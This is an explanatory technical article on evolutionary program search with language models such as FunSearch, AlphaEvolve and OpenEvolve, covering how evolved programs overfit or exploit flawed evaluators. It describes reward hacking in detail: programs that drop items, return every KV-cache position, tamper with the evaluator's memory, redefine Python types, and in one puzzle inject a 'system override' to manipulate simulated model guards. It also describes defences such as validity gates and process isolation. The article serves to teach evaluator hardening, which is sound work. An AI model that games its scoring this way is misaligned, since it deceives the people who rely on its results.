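# Overfitting and Evaluator Exploitation in Evolutionary Program Search with Language Models

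## How language models evolve programs, and three ways a high score can mislead

Evolutionary program search is a way of improving a computer program by trial and selection. A large language model proposes changes to existing code, an automatic routine runs and scores each changed program, and the highest-scoring programs supply the material for the next round. Researchers and companies use it to look for mathematical objects, rules for packing and scheduling, and faster low-level code for chips. The idea of evolving programs is decades old, but in its earlier form, genetic programming, people had to specify by hand the kinds of change the system could make. A language model trained on a great deal of code makes sensible changes without such a list.

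The method suits problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to judge, so the result depends heavily on how answers are judged. A search returns the program that scored best, which may not be the one that will do the intended job best.

### One round of the search

To set up a search, the user writes a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The model proposes new programs, called candidate programs, and the evaluator runs each one and returns its score. Markers in the starting program show the editable region, which is the part the model may change. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve call this region the evolve block. The rest of the code stays as the user wrote it and connects the evolved part to the evaluator.

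Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write the loop in six lines in *AlphaEvolve*. Each iteration draws a parent program and other programs for inspiration, builds a prompt from them, gets an edit from the language model, applies it to the parent, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores.

The system stores programs in an archive and favours high scorers when drawing from it, but it doesn't draw only the very best, because an archive full of near-copies soon stops producing anything new. In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, the archive is divided into separate "islands" that evolve in parallel. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), every four hours the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. FunSearch puts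 two parents into each prompt, labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and has the model write version 2. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain more information, including the results of earlier runs and the user's notes on the problem. The model usually replies with an edit that gives a section of the current code and its replacement.

The evaluator then runs the new program on a set of instances, each a concrete problem such as one sequence of items to pack. The score is usually the average over these instances. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer, and stores the rest. OpenEvolve has no separate correctness check (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Let the Barbarians In*), so the user's evaluator has to reject incorrect programs.

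The prompt may describe the task in words, but the system selects programs by their scores. If a program scores high because of a flaw in the evaluator, the system treats it as a good parent and includes it in later prompts as an example to build on.

Searches differ greatly in how many programs they try. FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in December 2023, evolves a single function and drew on the order of a million samples from a fairly small model. *Evolution of Heuristics*, or EoH (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), evolves heuristics, which are rules that give good solutions quickly without a guarantee that they are the best. It keeps a plain-language description of each heuristic next to its code and evolves both. EoH needed 20 generations and 2,000 model queries to evolve a packing rule. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. It edits whole files, and thousands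 of samples are typically enough. The open-source version, *OpenEvolve* (2025), was announced six days later, and its example settings use 1,000 iterations.

Many runs are smaller still. Cheng and colleagues capped theirs at 100 iterations, and most of their ten case studies cost no more than a few tens of dollars. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes users ranging from the retailer Coolblue, with 200 iterations on a demand forecast, to the payments firm Klarna, with nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. For the largest runs, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of model calls per run. Even when a run makes only a hundred attempts, selecting them all on one number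 leaves many chances for luck or a flaw in the evaluator to raise the winning score.

### Packing items into bins

FunSearch and EoH used online bin packing as a test problem, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. The aim is to pack items of various sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. "Online" means that the items arrive one at a time and each must go permanently into a bin before later items are known.

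Two classical rules are in common use. First Fit puts each item into the first bin with enough room. Best Fit puts it into the fullest bin that can take it. Both open a new bin when the item fits nowhere. If bins have a capacity of 10 and two open bins are filled to 5 and 7, First Fit puts an item of size 3 into the first bin, while Best Fit puts it into the second, filling it exactly.

In both FunSearch and EoH, the model can edit only one small function. The function takes the item's size and the room left in each bin and returns a priority for each bin. Fixed code then puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. Best Fit can be written as one subtraction, item size minus room left. In the case just described, the bins have room for 5 and 3, so their priorities are −2 and 0, and the item goes into the fuller bin. FunSearch started from this one line and had the model write more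 elaborate formulas.

A bin count is hard to judge without something to compare it to, and finding the optimum takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore report excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the number needed. The simplest lower bound is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity, rounded up. FunSearch's results use a tighter bound called L2, but the two bounds are equal for the tiny sequences below.

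Suppose bins have capacity 10 and items of size 4, 4, 6, 6 arrive in that order. Best Fit puts both 4s into one bin, which leaves no room for a 6, so each 6 needs its own bin. That makes three bins against a lower bound of two, an excess of 50%. A second rule, the separating rule, gives every 4 its own bin and otherwise follows Best Fit. Each 6 then joins a 4, filling two bins exactly, and the excess is zero. The separating rule is a simplified, exaggerated version of the strategy that FunSearch found, which puts an item into the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise picks a bin with more room. This avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill.

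The separating rule works well if 6s arrive later. On the sequence 4, 4, 2, however, it uses two bins, while Best Fit fills one bin exactly.

Best Fit belongs to a class of rules that *Green Bin Packing* (2025) calls AnyFit, which never open a new bin while the item still fits into an open one. As *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) recounts, Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that Best Fit never needs more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, whatever items arrive. The separating rule is not an AnyFit rule, and it uses twice as many bins as necessary on a long run of only 4s. An evolved rule has no such guarantee until somebody proves one, but it can still be the better rule for a particular stream of items, which is the reason for evolving it.

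A third program places no items and uses no bins. If the evaluator counts bins without checking that every item is in one, no program can score better. Its excess is −100%, which is absurd enough that someone might notice. A version of Best Fit that leaves out only the last item would be harder to spot. On 4, 4, 6, 6 it uses two bins, for an excess of zero, the same score as the separating rule.

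### Exploits, overfitting and shift

The item-dropping program is an evaluator exploit, meaning that it scores well through a fault in the evaluator without doing the task. Many authors call this reward hacking. The problem is older than language models, and *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes it as familiar to most people who work with evolutionary methods. Real cases can be just as crude. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports an evaluator that never checked the length of the list a program returned. Others are harder to foresee. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, it found loopholes where the evaluator checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points. Users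 often learn what they should have checked only by watching a search go wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Overfitting can occur even when the evaluator works correctly. Suppose that half of a warehouse's sequences are 4, 4, 6, 6 and half are 4, 4, 2, and that the search set, the instances that guide the search, consists of three sequences drawn at random. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three are 4, 4, 6, 6. The separating rule then has an excess of 0%, compared with 50% for Best Fit, and wins the search. But over the warehouse's whole mix, its excess averages 50% and Best Fit's only 25%. (Both rules average two bins per sequence, but a wasted bin adds more to the percentage when the sequence is short.) Every packing was valid and counted correctly,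 but the search chose a program that suited an unrepresentative sample.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, about half of them on programming-contest problems that have both public and private tests. When they rescored the contest programs on the private tests, two of the four search frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the program from OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while the program from ShinkaEvolve, another open-source framework, lost 1,610 although its public score had gone up. Rounding is unlikely to explain a reversal that large, but the percentages are rough because the comparison covers 30 pairs of run and problem.

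Suppose instead that every sequence at the warehouse is 4, 4, 6, 6. The separating rule is right for this warehouse, and testing it on any number of fresh sequences will confirm that. Then a large customer changes its orders, the sequences become 4, 4, 2, and the excess rises to 100%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a program was evolved on and those it receives in use. The program and the input it handles badly are the same as in the overfitting example, but here 4, 4, 2 was not part of the distribution that the search set came from. A larger sample would probably have included it in the overfitting example, but no sample size would have helped here.

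### The score as a sum of three gaps

The distinction can be put as arithmetic. Measure quality as minus the excess percentage, so that higher is better and 0 means no waste, and count every unpacked item as if it needed a bin of its own. For a given program, let

- E be the score that the evaluator reports on the search set,
- S be the program's true quality on the search set,
- D be its average true quality over the distribution the search set came from,
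- U be its average true quality on the inputs it meets in use.

Then the reported score minus the value in use is

E − U = (E − S) + (S − D) + (D − U).

This holds for every program, since S and D cancel. An exploit makes E − S large, overfitting makes S − D large, and a harmful shift makes D − U large. The warehouse stories give these values:

| Program and circumstances | E | S | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
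| Item-dropping program; all sequences are 4, 4, 6, 6 | +100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Separating rule; half of all sequences are 4, 4, 2, but the search set has none | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Separating rule; evolved where all sequences are 4, 4, 6, 6, used where all are 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Separating rule; search set and distribution as in the second row, used where all are 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −100 |

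The user loses 100 points in each of the last two rows. In the final row, a larger search set would probably have eliminated the whole loss, even though S − D accounts for only 50 of the 100 points. The larger set would probably have contained enough 4, 4, 2 sequences for the search to select Best Fit, which wastes nothing on them. In the row above, no number of search instances would have helped.

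Two of the gaps tend to grow through selection. A search keeps the programs with the highest E, and among equally good programs, those are the ones the evaluator overrates or the sample happens to favour. D − U grows through specialisation. For example, the separating rule does badly on 4, 4, 2 for the same reason that it does well on 4, 4, 6, 6. Any of the gaps can also be negative, for instance when the inputs in use are easier than the search set, and a negative gap can hide a positive one. E − S also includes evaluator errors that no program exploits, because a simulator that leaves out something that lowers real performance will misjudge programs even when they don't take advantage of the omission.

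Users who want a single mathematical object need to worry only about E − S, because the program that finds the object does not have to run on new inputs. For example, FunSearch produced a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions in which no three vectors lie on a line, and anyone can check that property directly, regardless of how the set was found. A packing rule, in contrast, has to handle items that have not arrived yet.

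To find E − S, one keeps the same instances and checks the score independently, either by recounting the items and bins with code written separately from the evaluator or by having a person read the program. To find S − D, one keeps the scoring, if it is sound, and tests on new instances from the same distribution that were not used in the search or in choosing the winner. To find D − U, one needs inputs from where the program will be used, such as recent logs, or measurements taken once it is running.

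Held-out instances, the standard check for overfitting in machine learning, generally do not catch exploits if the same faulty evaluator scores them. Suppose the fault adds a bonus b to a program's score on every instance. Apart from sampling noise, the program scores S + b on the search set and D + b on the held-out set, where S and D are its scores without the bonus. The difference is S − D, so the bonus cancels. The item-dropping program uses zero bins on every sequence, so its score does not drop on held-out instances. Valid heuristics often lose a little on new instances, so the exploit looks better than they do by this test. The exception is an exploit tied to particular instances. A program that looks up stored answers to the search set, for example, scores worse on new instances because it has no answers for them. Conversely, recounting items on the search set detects dropped items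 but not overfitting, so it will never expose the separating rule, which packs every item.

Google's use of AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in its data centres is one example of how to cover all of this. Novikov and colleagues treat the task as bin packing, with jobs as the items and machines as bins that have two capacities, processor and memory. The evolved function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found can run the job, so it cannot score well by assigning a job to a machine that can't run it. The search ran on a simulator fed with historical snapshots of Google's workloads, and the team then tested the winning function on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed the function across its whole fleet, measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The 0.7% figure measures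 U directly, and Google could get it only by deploying the function.

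## Writing a score that only valid results can earn

A packing that leaves out an item is useless to a warehouse, however few bins it uses. An evaluator can enforce this with a hard gate, which gives any invalid result a failing score regardless of its other merits. Many evaluators instead subtract a penalty for each violation, or use a weighted sum that counts validity as one quality among several, alongside speed or cost. Under either method, an invalid program can outscore a valid one if breaking the constraint gains it more points than it loses.

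### What a violation has to cost

Take the sequence 4, 4, 6, 6 again, with bins of capacity 10. Let the score be minus the number of bins, minus a penalty for each item left unpacked. Four programs from the previous section then score as follows under three sizes of penalty:

| Program | Bins | Items left out | Penalty 0.4 | Penalty 0.6 | Penalty 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating rule | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
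| Best Fit | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Best Fit without the last item | 2 | 1 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| Program that packs nothing | 0 | 4 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

With a penalty of 0.4, the program that packs nothing ranks first. With a penalty of 0.6, the separating rule ranks first, but both item-dropping programs still beat Best Fit, and a search that starts from Best Fit will probably find them early and use them as parents. Only the last column ranks both valid programs above both invalid ones.

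Here, the penalty for each item left out must exceed 1, because leaving out an item saves at most the one bin it could have had to itself. In general, the penalty must exceed the largest gain a violation can produce, not just the average gain.

For some constraints, no penalty rate is high enough to deter every violation. Suppose bins have capacity 10, each bin saved is worth 1 point, and the evaluator subtracts 10 points per unit of overflow. Putting items of size 4, 4 and 2.01 in one bin gives an overflow of 0.01, which loses 0.1 points but saves a whole bin. Raising the rate to 100 points per unit makes the penalty equal to the gain, but replacing the 2.01 item with one of size 2.001 makes overfilling worthwhile again, because the penalty shrinks with the overflow while the gain stays at one bin. Squaring the violation makes the problem worse. If a violation of size v gains gv points and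 loses μv², then a small enough violation raises the score for every value of μ, and the best size is g/(2μ). Increasing μ reduces this size but never to zero. Constraints like these need a gate or a fixed penalty for any violation.

In the 67-problem AlphaEvolve study by Georgiev and colleagues, one penalty was barely large enough to make an invalid answer score worse than an easy valid one. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The evaluator counted the tiles and added penalties, so lower scores were better. Overlapping tiles brought an infinite penalty, but a row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares added only one point for each square too many or too few. On a 36 × 36 grid, the best valid tiling has 45 tiles and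 an easy one has 70. A single tile over the whole grid leaves no square uncovered, so it scores 1 for the tile plus 72 for the rows and columns. The total of 73 is only three points worse than the easy tiling. With half the penalty per square, the single tile would have scored 37, better than any valid tiling.

Another of their scores rules out such trades. The task was to find a large set of whole numbers up to N in which every pair meets a certain condition. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus a penalty of 1 for each pair that breaks the condition. The first term can't exceed 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below, and only a valid set can score above zero.

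### Google's advice on gates and partial credit

Google's documentation for AlphaEvolve customers recommends both gates and penalties, though not always consistently. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* starts with a single number that rises whenever the solution gets better. Code has to compute it, and the same program should always get the same number. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* sorts the tests into three tiers, which check first whether the code is safe and able to run, then whether it is correct and respects the constraints, and finally how well it performs. A program that fails the first tier should get a score such as −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores the program.

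A failure score like −10,000 excludes invalid programs reliably only if no valid program can score lower. Google's example of a speed score is minus the running time in milliseconds. On that scale, a correct program that takes 12 seconds scores −12,000, which is worse than failing. Averaging can also let an invalid program win. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, an invalid answer on an instance scores 0, and the evaluator averages over 20 instances. A valid program that scores 0.80 on every instance loses to one that scores 0.85 on 19 instances and fails on the last, because the second averages 0.8075. If one invalid answer makes a program unusable, the evaluator has to fail the whole program.

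Published advice conflicts on whether a partly correct program should earn a score. *Quantify the optimization target* says to keep correctness as a hard gate outside the reward, and calls this the primary defence against programs that game the metric. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, and soft penalties even for constraints that are hard in reality, because pass or fail alone gives the search no partial progress to build on. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* adds that coarse scores leave many programs tied, so a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt.

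Some evidence supports partial credit. Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements minus infinity. The same study used a pure gate for packing squares into a larger square, and matched the best known results for seven values of n but missed them for some larger ones. Without a run of the same problem under a softer score, we can't tell whether the gate caused those misses.

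An evaluator that adds partial credit to performance can score an incorrect program above a correct one. If the score is the share of tests passed plus a tenth of the speed-up, a correct program at the original speed gets 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. A program that skips the work needed for one test in five and runs five times as fast gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

The two recommendations are compatible if invalid programs are scored in a separate, lower range. A program that fails any test could score the share of tests it passes minus 1, regardless of its speed, and a program that passes them all could score its performance on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that passes four of five tests then scores −0.2, which is better than the −1 for passing none but worse than the score of any correct program.

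*Scoring approaches* uses the same idea to break ties in a game-playing task. The score is the number of matches won plus w times the share of available points. If w is below 1, no number of points can outweigh a match. If w is 2, a player with two wins and 95% of the points scores 3.9 and beats a player with three wins and 40% of the points, who scores 3.8. Google Cloud warns that a badly weighted secondary signal causes reward hacking.

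Weighted sums are still useful for goals that trade off, such as accuracy and speed, but the result depends on the units. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the score subtracts the running time in milliseconds, saving a tenth of a millisecond raises the score as much as gaining ten percentage points of accuracy. Google Cloud therefore recommends dividing each measure by its value for the starting program before weighting it. AlphaEvolve can also take several scores separately and keep the best program on each. A wrong program that returns instantly could then be kept as the fastest and used to generate new programs, so a program that fails a check should get a failure value on every measure.

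Google Cloud also advises against using a language model's ratings directly as the score, calling them slow, noisy and quickly exploited. For matters of taste, it suggests that an expert choose between pairs of outputs and the user fit a fixed formula to those choices. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the problem with a logic puzzle. The evolved programs questioned three guards, each simulated by a cheap language model, to find a $110 prize behind one of three doors. The score was the average winnings over 36 arrangements. A logically perfect strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models misunderstood convoluted questions. The search first found clearer wordings and then manipulative ones. The program that reached $110 announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

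### A missing slice in CacheCraft

A gate has to check the property that makes the task hard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a case where the gate didn't. Its method, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve to evolve rules for reducing a language model's memory use. As a model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or piece of a word). It reads this store, the KV cache, each time it writes a new token. With long prompts, the cache can need more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy chooses which tokens to keep in the cache and discards the rest. The compression ratio is the share discarded, so at 88%, about 491 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt remain.

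The evaluator applied a candidate policy and measured how well the model then did on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-context tasks scored out of 100. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 95.7 with no compression. A policy had to rate every token and return the positions of the k best, where k is the number it may keep. The original code ended with this line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
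```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions so that the k best come last, and the slice `[-k:]` cuts off everything before them. With ratings of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 and k = 2, the rearranged positions might be 0, 2, 3, 1 (Python counts from zero), and the slice keeps 3 and 1. In two of four runs, the language model wrote an edit that lost the slice:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
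```

This line returns every position. The code that compressed the cache did not enforce the policy's budget, and the evaluator never compared the length of the list with k. The model therefore kept its entire cache, and both programs scored 95.6 at a supposed 88% compression. The team thought this score was suspiciously close to 95.7, so they inspected the tokens and found that the policies had evicted nothing.

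Both programs had scored 95.6 with the exploit, but with the slice restored, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The first is close to ChunkKV, a hand-written method that scores 69.2 at this ratio, and the second is far below every method in the comparison. The exploit had therefore also hidden a 41-point difference between their underlying policies.

The team's first fix was an assertion that the number of returned positions equals the budget. CacheCraft's full rule for policies that choose single tokens demands exactly k positions, all different and all inside the prompt. A check along these lines enforces it:

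```python
kept = np.asarray(returned_positions)
valid = (
    kept.ndim == 1
    and np.issubdtype(kept.dtype, np.integer)
    and len(kept) == budget
    and len(np.unique(kept)) == budget
    and kept.min() >= 0
    and kept.max() < prompt_length
)
if not valid:
    return FAILURE
```

The evaluator should take `budget` and `prompt_length` from its own records, not from anything the candidate program can alter. CacheCraft runs its check at every stage of evaluation, including the first, which uses only a small part of the benchmark, and treats a violation as invalid output rather than low quality. Testing on fresh instances could not replace this check, as was also true for the item-dropping program.

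CacheCraft's rule is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because a whole number of blocks rarely matches the budget. The positions must be distinct and in range, and each prompt in a batch must have the same number of them. The block selector sets that number, which is safe as long as the selector is fixed code. If the model can edit the selector, the evaluator also needs an upper limit, such as the budget rounded up to the next full block (500 tokens in the example above).

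The same fault recurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations at 83% compression. At iteration 1073 the best program was valid and scored 90.70 on the larger of the two evaluation stages. At iteration 1264 a program scoring 95.61 replaced it. The selection function was now outside the editable region, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers around that region, and an edit had removed the slice from code that was meant to be fixed. The team reports the program from iteration 1073 as the result of the run. A length check would have rejected the later program because it tests what a program returns, regardless of which lines have changed.

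An earlier CacheCraft policy followed every rule but performed poorly at compression ratios above the 12% at which it was evolved. It scored 85.5 at 12%, but fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and about 40 points behind at 83%. This is a harmful shift, the D − U gap of the previous section, and no output check can detect it. The team moved the search to 83% and gave the policy different information. A user who needs a range of ratios can include several of them in the score from the start.

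### Conditions that hold everywhere, checked at points

A condition on every point of an interval is harder to check than a count of returned tokens, because there are only finitely many tokens. When the evaluator tested only some points, AlphaEvolve found loopholes between them, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as part of a "cheating phenomenon".

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a function must be positive on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

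f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.5

equals 0.5 at all eleven points, since the cosine is 1 at each of them. Halfway between two neighbouring points the cosine is −1 and f is −1.5. In fact f is negative on two thirds of the interval. A grid of 1,001 points exposes this function, but cos(2000πx) − 0.5 passes the finer grid in the same way.

AlphaEvolve found a related loophole in a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph when a given share of all possible edges is present. Plotting this minimum against the share of edges gives a curve. Each program submitted 100 graphs, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

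Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, however, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it, where no graph exists. For example, the curve passes through (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 2/9). Halfway between them, at an edge share of 7/12, the straight line is at 0.111, while the known formula for the curve gives 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum. The team noticed because the exact answer was already known, but on an open problem they could have mistaken the same result for a discovery.

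The fix replaced the straight lines with an upper bound that always holds. The minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of edges grows, and it rises at most three times as fast. Between the two points above, the curve therefore can't be higher than 2/9 or three times the distance from 1/2, whichever is smaller. At 7/12 those limits are 0.222 and 0.250, so the evaluator uses 0.222. Gaps between the submitted points now make the area too large instead of too small, so a program improves its score by filling them with good graphs. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

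A limit on steepness also fixes the positivity test. Suppose a function can't change by more than L per unit of distance and the grid points are h apart. Every point is within h/2 of a grid point, so the function is positive everywhere if it exceeds Lh/2 at each grid point. With L = 4 and h = 0.1, the evaluator should require grid values above 0.2. The cosine function above has L = 20π, about 63, so its grid values would have to exceed 3.1, but they are only 0.5. L has to follow from a restriction on the allowed functions, because estimating it from neighbouring grid values would give zero for the cosine.

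Users can also restrict answers to a form that a finite calculation can check completely. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always produced highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. The team says it would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, which worked on several neighbouring problems. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so there are no gaps between sample points to exploit.

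### Packing 26 circles

Rounding in computer arithmetic causes a smaller version of the same problem. A popular test for these systems is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. In the best packings many circles touch exactly, and rounding can make them appear to overlap slightly, so some evaluators accept a small overlap.

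Suppose the evaluator lets circles overlap each other or cross a wall by up to 0.000001. Start with a valid packing and increase every radius by 0.0000005. Two circles that touched now overlap by 0.000001, and a circle that touched a wall crosses it by 0.0000005. The evaluator accepts both. The sum of the 26 radii has grown by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, although the circles no longer fit.

Evaluators use different tolerances. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve's circle-packing example allows 0.000001, ShinkaEvolve allows 0.0000001, and AlphaEvolve allows no overlap. The uniform increase therefore adds 0.000013 to the score under OpenEvolve's rule, 0.0000013 under ShinkaEvolve's, and nothing under AlphaEvolve's.

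These amounts are small next to the main published improvements. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586276. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, passed that figure within 150 program evaluations, and *ThetaEvolve* gives their sum as 2.635983283. The lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, roughly nine times what even OpenEvolve's tolerance could add, so ShinkaEvolve's packing is better, though this is weaker evidence that its search system is better. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the published AlphaEvolve packing was simplified, with values truncated to a precision sufficient to improve the third decimal place, and that a brief later run overtook the newer results.

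When two sums are nearly equal, the evaluator's tolerance can decide which ranks higher. Georgiev and colleagues also cite a comment in OpenEvolve's code repository about a packing with a sum of 2.635977, which is about 0.000006 below ShinkaEvolve's. If that figure is exact, inflating the circles within OpenEvolve's tolerance would raise the sum to 2.635990, above ShinkaEvolve's. A target copied from another system's evaluator is risky for the same reason. *CodeEvolve* (2025) includes a prompt to beat AlphaEvolve's sum, which is stated to 16 decimal places. Under a tolerance of 0.000001, AlphaEvolve's own packing with slightly larger circles would meet that target.

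### When a relaxed score can guide the search

A tolerance does little harm if it affects only the search. *ThetaEvolve* uses OpenEvolve's tolerance while programs evolve, but it treats zero tolerance as the real task and shrinks the circles afterwards to get a valid packing.

Any packing that passes the relaxed check can be made valid by shrinking it, which lowers the score by less than 0.000016. Taking 0.0000005 off every radius removes all overlap between circles and lowers the score by 0.000013. Some circles may still stick out of the square by up to 0.0000005 on each side. Scaling the whole packing down by a factor of 1.000001 brings them inside and lowers the score by another 0.0000026.

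A limit like this makes a relaxed score safe to search with. Suppose repair never raises a candidate's score and lowers it by at most ε. Let W be the candidate with the highest relaxed score and B the one with the highest repaired score. W's relaxed score is at least as high as B's, which is at least as high as B's repaired score. Since repair lowers W's score by at most ε, W's repaired score is within ε of B's. To eliminate that difference, the user can repair every candidate whose relaxed score is within ε of W's and choose the one with the highest repaired score.

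In CacheCraft, by contrast, restoring the slice lowered one program's score by 27 points and the other's by 69. Because these drops were so large and unequal, the faulty score could not reliably show which policy was better. An exact check at the end would have kept the team from accepting a bad program, but the search would still have wasted iterations building on one.

Georgiev and colleagues used relaxed scores successfully where a rigorous step could follow. In one problem, the aim was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, and the score measured how far the spheres overlapped. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The result was 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. In a search for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends,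 they estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 and proved that it is at least 1.81. Even the proven bound exceeds their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77. In a problem about evenly spread points on a sphere, they accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof that an exact one lies nearby to future work, so those arrangements are still unproven candidates.

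The exact check can be too slow to run on every program. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and could be fooled, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In such cases, the slow check can run whenever a program gets the best score so far. A program that fails this check should be removed from the archive, or the search will keep using it as a parent.

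## Keeping the evolved code from changing its own score

The length check for CacheCraft works only if `budget` holds the right number and `len` measures length. A candidate program that runs in the same process as the evaluator can change either one, because both are ordinary Python objects. According to the documentation of PyGPUBench, an open-source tool for timing GPU code, the whole Python runtime becomes untrustworthy as soon as any user code runs.

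One line can be enough. Suppose the bin-packing evaluator keeps the room left in each open bin in an array and passes that same array to the evolved function, which ranks the bins. A candidate program could look like this:

```python
def priority(item, room):
    room[:] = 1000
    return item - room
```

The last line implements Best Fit. The line before it overwrites the evaluator's records, so every later item fits into the first bin. On items of size 4, 4, 6 and 6, the program uses one bin against a lower bound of two, an excess of −50%. Passing a copy of the array would stop this program, but a program could tamper with many other objects in the process.

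### What a candidate program can reach

| Within reach | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | The program returns a stored answer and does no work | Keep the answers in another process and send only the inputs |
| Memory | The program alters the evaluator's records, or returns a block of memory that still holds the reference result | Use a separate process; on a graphics processor, also run the candidate before the reference |
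| Clocks | The program replaces the timing function, or works while the timer is off | Measure from outside, from sending the input to receiving the full output |
| Random seeds | The program works out the test inputs in advance, or resets the seed to get easy ones | Generate the inputs in the evaluator's process after the code is fixed |
| Type definitions | The program returns an object with a false length, or one that equals everything | Accept only plain numbers and text |
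| Scoring code | The program swaps the scoring function for one that returns a high number | Score in a process, and from files, that the program cannot change |

The type definitions are easy to overlook. A Python class can define what `len` and `==` return for its objects, and one AlphaEvolve user reported a program that redefined the list type. Plain text carries no such definitions, so a short function that exchanges text with a separate process removes several of these risks:

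```python
def run_candidate(program_file, instance):
    start = time.perf_counter()
    process = subprocess.run(
        ["python", program_file],
        input=json.dumps(instance),
        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=60,
    )
    seconds = time.perf_counter() - start
    return json.loads(process.stdout), seconds
```

Any change the candidate program makes to `len` or the clock now affects only its own process. The program can still read and write files, so it should run in a container or under an account with no access to the scoring code, the reference answers or the network.

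For online bin packing, this function lets the evolved code see items that have not arrived yet, because the instance includes them. The evaluator should instead keep the process open, send one item at a time with the room left in each bin, and read back one bin number.

Even plain numbers can get past a carelessly written gate. Python's JSON reader accepts NaN, which marks an undefined number, and checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number always gives false. A gate that rejects an answer `if error > 0.01` therefore lets an error of NaN through. The condition `if not error <= 0.01` rejects it.

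Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, so that the same program always gets the same score. This is safe if the evaluator passes the program only the generated inputs, not the seed. Later candidates will still be tested on the same inputs as earlier ones, so the final measurement needs new inputs generated after the winning code is chosen.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI had to correct its claims about a system that evolved CUDA kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, took 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, each an operation written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Language models translated the operations into kernels and then evolved them for speed, while an evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's.

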